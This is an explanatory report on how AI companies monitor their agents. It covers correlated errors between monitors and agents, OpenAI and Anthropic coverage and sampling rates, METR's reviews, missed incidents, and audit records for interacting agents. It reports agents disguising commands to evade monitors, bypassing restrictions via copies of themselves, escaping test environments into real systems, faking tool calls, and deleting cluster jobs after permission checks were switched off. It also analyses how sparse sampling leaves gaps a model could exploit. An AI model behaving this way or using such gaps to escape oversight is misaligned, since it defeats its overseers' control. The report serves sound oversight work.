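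### When the monitor shares the agent's mistakes

Before running the final version of his experiment, Xu asked two leading AI models to check the test material for flaws. Both approved all 40 scenarios, which looked like confirmation, but they had missed the same flaw. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance just by being suspicious of large values. Correcting this overturned three of the study's findings.

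Suppose an agent makes a false assumption about how a piece of software works and writes code based on it. A monitor model with the same false belief will read the code and find nothing wrong. Adding a second copy of the monitor wouldn't help much, because it would have the same belief.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

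In one test where a model graded another without an answer key, the grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their answers wrong whenever it didn't know the right one. A monitor weaker than its agent could have both problems, missing the errors they share and raising false alarms about work it doesn't understand.

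Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. In its simplest form it is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy match in this way on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full version of the measure also includes which wrong answer each model is most likely to give, and how likely it is to give it.

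Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others and found that every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after they accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

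In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, monitors will become more likely to share the agents' blind spots as companies rely on them more.

Both studies used models that are now old and tested them on multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from spotting bad actions. More recent work suggests that the problem persists in newer models and different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models specialised for grading text against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and switching to each vendor's more advanced model didn't change that. Some of these shared errors may come from criteria that leave human conventions unstated, in which case clearer instructions could help.

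### The strongest monitor or the most independent one?

Companies often have to choose between a monitor that makes few mistakes and one whose mistakes differ from the agent's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how the two trade off. They consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p and q, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

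chance that both accept a false claim = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. Suppose the agent accepts 20% of false claims, and the company has four possible monitors.

| Monitor | Monitor's error rate | Correlation with the agent's errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
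| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 6.7% |
| Fully independent, less accurate | 15% | 0 | 3.0% |

The error rates are invented, but Gorbett and colleagues did measure average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With those numbers, switching to a monitor from another family helps only if its error rate stays below about 14%. A fully independent monitor could have an error rate of 31% and still let slightly less through than the monitor from the agent's family.

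Their measurements suggest that pairing models from different families helps little. They tested 15 openly available models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

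A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. This check misses errors where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the most consistent models are likely to have errors of that kind.

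On this evidence, a company choosing between two AI monitors should usually take the more accurate one, unless they are about equally accurate. Real independence is worth a lot more, but it may have to come from something other than another language model. Xu's 20-line program contained almost no knowledge, but there was no reason to expect it to share a language model's blind spots.

These studies measured unintentional mistakes. Deliberate misbehavior gives a company another reason to want a monitor that is independent of the agent, because an agent may be able to predict what a copy of itself would overlook.

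### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can miss a lot even when they make an effort, though they seem like a good independent check because people don't learn the way language models do. Tired reviewers also approve too much, as Anthropic's study of permission prompts showed.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. On 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

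Most people checked the code, but their checks often couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. The output might look fine when rerunning the supplied example, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero.

| How far participants got | Number of silent defects, out of 71 |
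|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading and editing the code directly. They most often failed because they did some checking but none of it was relevant, much as Xu's monitors struggled until they had a rule. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

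A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second figure comes from just six people. The tasks were also short and artificial, and a developer who knows a project well might do better.

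People also judge less independently once they have seen the model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5 about each one. GPT-3.5 answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. People who consulted it answered 71% correctly, slightly worse than if they had accepted its answers. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

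Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their results overall.

In a second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers and spent about 20 minutes per question researching them online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their research made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but were no more accurate than the others.

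Earlier results were more encouraging, because people working with a model could beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and concluded that part of the advantage probably came from people knowing things the model didn't. Reviewers can expect that advantage to shrink as models improve, except where they know something the model can't access, such as what the user actually wanted.

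## How much of what agents do do AI companies monitor?

The catch rates in the last two sections come from tests in which the monitor always read the session in question, but inside AI companies it often doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed how much of their own agents' work they monitor. The share ranges from nearly all of it to one request in 5,000, depending on the company and the kind of work.

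### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. After a session ended, it read everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. More serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom setups and agents running locally.

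The system had run for five months and processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, and many came from staff testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read every one. No conversation outside testing reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own goals.

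The monitor did find agents misbehaving in smaller ways. Some agents disguised commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, something automated kept asking a model for the time. After hundreds of requests, the model began writing replies that looked like attempts to hijack whatever was reading them, including an instruction to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but some people who read the transcript thought the model was trying to make the requests stop. How serious an alert looks depends partly on how the reviewer interprets the model's behavior.

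How reassuring it is that nothing reached the top level depends much more on the share of scheming the monitor would recognise than on the number of sessions it read. Suppose it read ten million sessions and found no scheming. If it would have recognised every case, then by a standard statistical rule the true rate is very probably below 3 in 10 million. If it would have recognised only a tenth of cases, the limit rises to 3 in a million, which is still low. But if it can't recognise scheming at all, the ten million sessions provide no evidence about how common scheming is.

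OpenAI's main evidence about the catch rate is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If a monitor catches five out of five cases, its true catch rate could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. With twenty out of twenty, the lower limit would be 86%. Employees also report only what they notice, so their reports probably lean towards obvious cases.

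The OpenAI researcher who presented the work answered that current models seem bad at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, so an agent planning to evade the monitor would probably give itself away while planning. The researcher also called it a high priority to attack the monitor deliberately and to train models to hide their reasoning, to see what happens.

### Should a company's newest model monitor itself?

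GPT-5.4 monitored agents that ran on GPT-5.4 itself or closely related models. If the model started scheming, the copy acting as the monitor might deliberately leave it unreported.

The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and said OpenAI needed to measure it, but thought it best to rely mainly on the most powerful models for now. The misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly an obsession with finishing the task, or with appearing to have finished it. An agent like that has no obvious reason to protect another agent, and a strong monitor is better at noticing when an agent has cut corners. OpenAI also runs several monitors, including older models, over every trajectory, so a new model would have to get past monitors that aren't copies of it.

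This arrangement seems sensible for the problem OpenAI describes. It would protect less well against a model with longer-term goals, and older models may share some of the newer model's blind spots.

### Why METR's figure for OpenAI was lower

In October 2026 METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, published the results of a pilot exercise inside OpenAI. For internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That estimate implies that 6% to 25% of the traffic went unmonitored, 60 to 250 times the 0.1% that OpenAI had given in March.

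The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI's was for coding agents in March, while METR's covered agent traffic in general, but only from newer, stronger models. A company can monitor nearly all of its agents' coding while employees start using agents for other work that nobody has connected to the monitor. Outsiders who remembered the 99.9% would still have greatly overestimated how much OpenAI could see. METR's figure is also an upper limit on how much the monitors read, because traffic eligible for monitoring can go unread if something fails.

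METR also found several vulnerabilities that agents could, in principle, have used to avoid or switch off monitoring. OpenAI has since said it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic monitors a smaller and more uneven share of its agents' work. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the details and covers events up to mid-July. Two commentaries give the same monitoring figures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is and *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, who condenses Anthropic's description.

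Anthropic uses two monitors. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the agent wrote at a given step, including its reasoning. The other runs on the newer Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, meaning the input the agent was responding to.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Agent's output | All |
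| Other steps with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a real impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads anything the first one flags. These rates apply to most internal users. Anthropic excludes some non-coding uses, though it logs most of that traffic.

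The second monitor sees more than the 25% figure suggests. An agent's prompt usually contains the session's history, so a monitor that reads one late step can see much of what led up to it. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the second monitor at some point.

Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the specifics out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and future training data. When it asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones Anthropic had in mind. thezvi found this less comforting than Anthropic did and wanted its best models and people to keep looking for ways to turn the monitors off until they ran out of ideas. thezvi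 also argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have some random chance of being read. The 0.02% sample would come close to that if Anthropic applied it consistently.

OpenAI's researcher faced a related objection, that publishing coverage figures lets a future model estimate how likely it is to be caught. The researcher thought making monitoring an industry norm was more important, and believed other companies were behind OpenAI in resources, coverage and the capability of their monitors. A sufficiently capable model might already assume that everything it does is monitored, in which case publishing a low figure would be worse than publishing a high one.

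### What a small sample can catch

Suppose agents do ten harmful things, and the company reads each with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that it reads at least one is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰, by the same arithmetic as for a monitor with several chances to catch an agent.

| Share read | Chance of reading at least one of ten | Harmful events needed for a 95% chance of reading one |
|---|---|---|
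| 25% | 94% | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 2% | About 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | About 15,000 |

A monitor can read an event and fail to recognise it. If it catches 80% of what it reads, the 94% in the first row falls to 89%. Even a mediocre monitor with 25% coverage is therefore far better than a perfect one with 0.2%.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access and was running without its usual safeguards.

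The 2% figure is too low for some kinds of misconduct, though. Anthropic samples individual steps, so a long session gives it many chances to catch a problem. If each of the ten bad sessions had 100 steps, and any one of those steps would reveal the problem, a 0.2% sample would have an 86% chance of including at least one of those 1,000 steps. Longer sessions don't improve the odds of catching misconduct that shows up in only a single command.

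Small samples are also fairly good at measuring common problems. A 0.2% sample of a million transcripts contains 2,000, and a bad habit that affects one transcript in a hundred should appear in about twenty of them. But if the company reads those 2,000 and finds nothing, there could still be as many as 1,500 bad transcripts in the million. A sample is therefore enough to learn whether agents tend to cut corners, but to stop a single agent from attacking somebody's server, the company needs to monitor nearly everything that agent could do.

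### Incidents that monitoring missed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. Anthropic's routine monitoring had not alerted it to any of them. ai.rud.is reports that all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating that summer happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

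The retrospective search also missed an incident, this time because it didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic used an AI agent to quickly search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but left out a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident from January, seven months earlier.

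*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read those more closely and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is good evidence that a company can search an enormous archive when it has a reason to. But by then Anthropic knew what it was looking for, an advantage that everyday monitoring lacks. A scan for web addresses would probably miss an agent that quietly weakened a safety experiment without using the internet. Market regulators had the same difficulty with spoofing, which was easy to find in the order records once somebody thought to look for it.

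Another incident left almost no records to search. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors didn't cover it. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents (further agents that do parts of the task) with their permission checks switched off. The monitors didn't cover the sub-agents either. One of them deleted many jobs running on the cluster, and people found out because the jobs were missing.

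Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but Anthropic can't confirm it without a monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping its permission checks. When Anthropic published the report, offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

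A third gap involved people rather than agents, but any monitor's failure could stay hidden in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months reviewers had no flags to check and no sign that any were missing. Anthropic later ran a model over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Reviewers can't tell a monitor that has stopped working from one with nothing to report unless someone regularly tests it with cases it should flag.

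### Fifty transcripts a week

Monitoring more traffic also produces more flags, which somebody has to deal with. If ten of 100,000 trajectories are bad, a monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate will flag eight of the bad ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 600 is real.

In the period the August report covers, Anthropic's researchers were still reading around 50 trajectories a week by hand. At that pace, reading 5,000 flags would take almost two years. A random 50 would have about an 8% chance of including even one of the eight real cases, so finding them depends mostly on how the company chooses which 50 to read.

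At Anthropic, a second-stage filter mostly determines which of the monitors' flags reach researchers. In Anthropic's own tests, as thezvi recounts them, the filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185. It also discarded many true positives, including most of them in two cases.

In the example, the filter is worth using even if it throws away half of the real cases it receives. Dividing the false alarms by 185 leaves about 27, and four real cases remain. The researchers then have 31 trajectories to read, which they can do in one week. They would see four of the ten bad trajectories, whereas a random sample of 50 would usually include none.

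The bigger worry, which thezvi also raises, is that the filter may always discard the same kind of real case because that kind resembles a common false alarm. A person would then never see the problem, however often it recurred, whereas a repeated problem would eventually reach someone if the filter's mistakes were more or less random.

The filter may also leave too much for people to read. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to figures Pistillo and colleagues collected. If nearly all of those were false alarms and the filter did as well as in the tests, more than 500 would be left each week, about ten times as many as the researchers read. Each company decides for itself what counts as an alert, so Anthropic's figure can't be fairly compared with OpenAI's seven moderate alerts a day.

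### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its offline monitoring to cover "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This seems aimed at the kind of traffic it had been sampling at 0.2%, but Anthropic didn't give the new sampling rate. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than standard, as had happened on the cluster.

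The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a version of its new escape-blocking monitor for them, adapted so that training wouldn't reward a model for evading it. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or an updated monitor.

Because the July incidents took place in an outside partner's test environment, Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These organisations should check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits, and continuously monitor its reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic relies on its partners to do all this, so its coverage of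 these tests depends on how well they monitor them.

### What METR could check

Most of these figures come from the companies. METR has done more than any other outside group to test them, on terms that varied a lot between exercises.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was its broadest assessment and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it robust against serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that robustness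 to increase substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the exercise silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and each could redact information about itself. METR acknowledges that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell from the report which of the four companies monitors its agents best.

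A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but had planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors reading those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which do much of their planning in a chain of thought that monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

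So the safety of Anthropic's system depended heavily on models writing out their reasoning. If future models can plan an attack without writing it down, the researcher's success becomes the more relevant result. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and said that all of them were less severe than others it already knew about.

In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and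 it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers could judge whether the report's argument held together, but unlike METR at OpenAI, they could not go into the system and count how much traffic the monitors read.

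On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). With this access, METR could check the sampling rates against the logs and look at what the second-stage filter discards.

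### What does monitoring cost?

Neither company appears to have published how much money or computing power it devotes to monitoring, though the design of Anthropic's system gives some hints.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each adds 500 tokens (a few hundred words) to the session. A monitor that reads only the new text at each step reads 100,000 tokens at most. One that rereads the whole history at every step reads about 10 million, and doing so at only a quarter of the steps still takes about 2.5 million. AI companies can reuse much of the computation for repeated text, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, it probably helps explain why Anthropic runs its output-only monitor on all the common agent traffic and the fuller one on a sample. OpenAI avoids most of the repetition by reading a session once, after it ends, but that wouldn't work for a monitor that has to approve each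 action before the agent takes it.

Using older models as extra monitors doesn't necessarily save much money. Newer models are sometimes cheaper per token than the ones they replaced, so an older monitor may cost more to run than the newer one it supplements.

Human review looks cheap by comparison. If a researcher needed a full hour for each trajectory, reviewing 50 a week would take little more than one full-time job, at a company running about 30,000 agents at a time. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features in the meantime. That effort was much broader than monitoring, but it suggests that the company could probably afford a second or third reviewer.

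Some of the limits may be practical. Good reviewers need to understand the research they are checking, and each new kind of agent software has to be connected to the monitors before they can read its traffic. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from these problems and how much from a decision to use the computing power for something else. Companies would help a lot by publishing both the share of their agent computing that goes to monitoring and the share of agent traffic that the monitors read.

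## What would a record of many interacting agents need to contain?

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents, but agents also interact with other companies' agents. If something goes wrong between two companies' agents, each company has a record of only its own side.

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent for purchasing. At 9:00 on Monday a manager tells it to "clear out duplicate orders before the end of the month". The agent starts three sub-agents, one for each wholesaler. At 9:06 one of them writes to a wholesaler's agent, "Please cancel the duplicates on our account." A minute later the wholesaler's agent cancels 40 orders. Thirty-one are real duplicates, but the other nine are standing weekly orders for insulin, which look like duplicates because the product and quantity never change. As a result, nine branches run out of insulin on Friday.

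The pharmacy's log shows a polite request and the reply "Done". The wholesaler's log shows a request from a long-standing customer, followed by 40 cancellations. Based on these logs, each company can reasonably blame the other.

### What an investigator needs to know

The manager's vague instruction may not be the whole explanation. The purchasing agent might have known about the standing orders and not told the sub-agent. The sub-agent might have read an email containing a planted instruction. The wholesaler might have moved its agent to a new model over the weekend. Or someone might have impersonated the pharmacy. To tell these apart, an investigator needs nine kinds of information, most of which have some equivalent in trading records such as the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

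| Field | What it would settle in the insulin case | Closest equivalent in trading records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Whether the pharmacy's sub-agent really sent the 9:06 message | The reporting firm's ID |
| Person or firm it acts for | Whose authority the sub-agent was using | The customer ID |
| Parent task | Which instruction led to the message, and through which agents | The order number that links every handover |
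| Model version | Whether a recent update changed how the wholesaler's agent treats repeat orders | Nothing close |
| Permissions | Whether the wholesaler let its agent cancel medicines without asking a person | The order's own limits on price and quantity |
| Tool calls and results | Which orders the agent cancelled | Reports of new, changed, cancelled and completed orders |
| Messages received | What each agent had read before it acted | The second broker's report of a handover |
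| Synchronised time | In what order the two companies' agents acted | Timestamps from synchronised clocks |
| Protection against alteration | Whether either company edited its log after the shortage | Separate reports from both sides of a handover |

"Messages received" has to include the emails, files and web pages an agent reads, since a planted instruction could be in any of them. "Model version" should include the standing instructions a company gives its agent, because changing them can affect its behaviour as much as changing the model.

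These two fields would matter even in a market that already has an audit trail. Wang and Saxena (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026) note that the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. They showed three AI models a fake headline, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. After a real crash like that, the CAT would show that many customers had sold the same share at about the same time, but not that their agents ran on the same model and had read the same headline.

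### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

The identifiers, links between records and synchronised clocks used in trading should work fairly well for agents too. Clocks are probably easier to synchronise closely enough for agents, because a gap of 100 milliseconds between two firms' clocks makes little difference when each step takes an agent several seconds.

The content of the records is much harder to compare. A trading message has fixed fields that a computer can sort and compare. The pharmacy's sub-agent wrote an ordinary sentence, and the trouble came from how the wholesaler's agent interpreted "duplicates". A database can count cancellations, but finding ambiguous instructions requires a person or an AI monitor to read the text, and both make mistakes.

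Agents also have no equivalent of an exchange that handles every message. The two companies' agents could communicate through email, a direct connection or a shared spreadsheet, and no outside organisation would see all three. If they used a spreadsheet, there might be no message to log, only a changed cell that the other agent reads an hour later.

Trading records don't include a trader's reasoning, which is one reason spoofing is hard to prove. An agent's chain of thought could be better evidence than investigators usually have, if they can get it. But the pharmacy probably rents its model from an AI company, which may give customers only a summary of the reasoning. The wholesaler may rent from a different AI company, so the evidence could be split among four companies.

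Even a complete record might not show who was at fault. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It also warns that secret coordination between agents can look the same as harmless conversation, even to someone who sees every message. Nobody conspired in the insulin case, but the investigator could read every step and find no agent that clearly broke a rule. The law and the contract between the pharmacy and the wholesaler determine whether the pharmacy should have written a clearer request or the wholesaler should have checked before cancelling medicine.

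### Identifiers, logs and live monitoring

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures that would together supply most of the fields in the table. Agents still struggled with simple tasks at the time, and the paper offered the measures as options to study, without calling for immediate adoption.

The first is an agent identifier, which shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent and perhaps which one. In a request from one program to another, it could be a line in the header, which comes before the content. With a general label, the wholesaler would at least know that no person had written the message. It could also check whether this agent had permission to cancel orders if the identifier were unique.

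The identifier can also lead to an "agent card" describing the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that the card could include test results and past incidents for the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, whether a person or another agent started it, and who is responsible for it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could use the identifier from the transactions to find the card, then ask the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down.

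Activity logs record what an agent received and did. Both the company running the agent and the company whose tool it uses can keep them, which gives investigators two views of the same event. Some logs need to outlast the agent, because harm can appear late or a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. In the second case, an investigator might have to treat the two agents' logs as one.

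Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and doesn't require anyone to store it, so it suits business customers who don't want an AI company keeping their data. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, but it can also combine signals from several agents, such as prices moving together in a way that suggests collusion. It would do little to help reconstruct the insulin case. Google kept logs for 72 hours under its "no-logging" terms at the time, and the branches ran out four days after the cancellations, so logs of the cancellations kept under those terms would already have expired.

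Companies may not bother with identifiers unless they have a reason to, so Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could turn away agents without them. An agent might get around this by using a service's website as a person would. The rule could also push people towards agents from a few large companies, which might log far more than they need. To reduce that risk, Chan and colleagues propose free, open-source identifiers for people to add to their own agents, with independent bodies to certify them. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for riskier services.

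Identifiers don't solve attribution across companies. The wholesaler could verify that a message came from the pharmacy's agent and still not know which task had led to it. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If nobody registers a sub-agent, the chain has a gap, similar to the one left by the unmonitored sub-agent on Anthropic's computing cluster.

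### What engineers have drafted since

Several proposals for agent records have appeared at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can post a draft there, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by hosting it.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) concentrate on the parent task in their IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They argue that existing logs often capture isolated events but don't consistently show who delegated what, what the user wanted or how permissions changed. In their design, each system writes its own records and passes some shared information along with the work.

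In the insulin case, the purchasing agent might attach a task number to everything it starts. The sub-agent would put the number in its message, and the wholesaler's agent would record it beside each cancellation. An investigator could then ask both companies for every record with that number.

The CAT also links records from different firms, but a central system matches them afterwards. A number that travels with the work doesn't need a central system, but the chain of records breaks if anyone drops the number. If each handover preserves it 95% of the time, it survives five handovers only 77% of the time. An agent with something to hide could drop it deliberately, so companies would have good reason to refuse important requests that arrive without a number.

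*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for individual records. It requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a trust level, and it links the records by including in each one a hash of the record before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single letter gives a different code. If the wholesaler edited its record of the 9:07 cancellations, the hash in the next record would no longer match.

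The wholesaler could hide the edit by recalculating the hash in every later record. To prevent this, someone outside the company needs to keep a copy of a recent hash and compare it with the log.

Another IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, has the log's operator sign each entry with a key that the agent doesn't control, so the agent can't forge its own record. A dishonest operator could still forge entries.

Neither technique ensures that the original entry is true. Agents in the Hugging Face incident faked their tool calls, and a hash chain would have preserved the fakes unchanged. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a data format meant to help show that a record matches what the agent did. Collecting a report from each side, as the CAT does, would also help, because the pharmacy's sub-agent can't easily fake a message that the wholesaler has also logged.

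This work is at an early stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposed IETF session on the subject, still listed a data model for the records among its needs. It named one logging framework as a possible implementation and marked it "TBD".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The website Attribit ID lists the paper's five areas, which include delegation and logging, and points out that none covers how to revoke an agent's access. The paper proposes a demonstration project and doesn't require companies to do anything.

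### What the law requires

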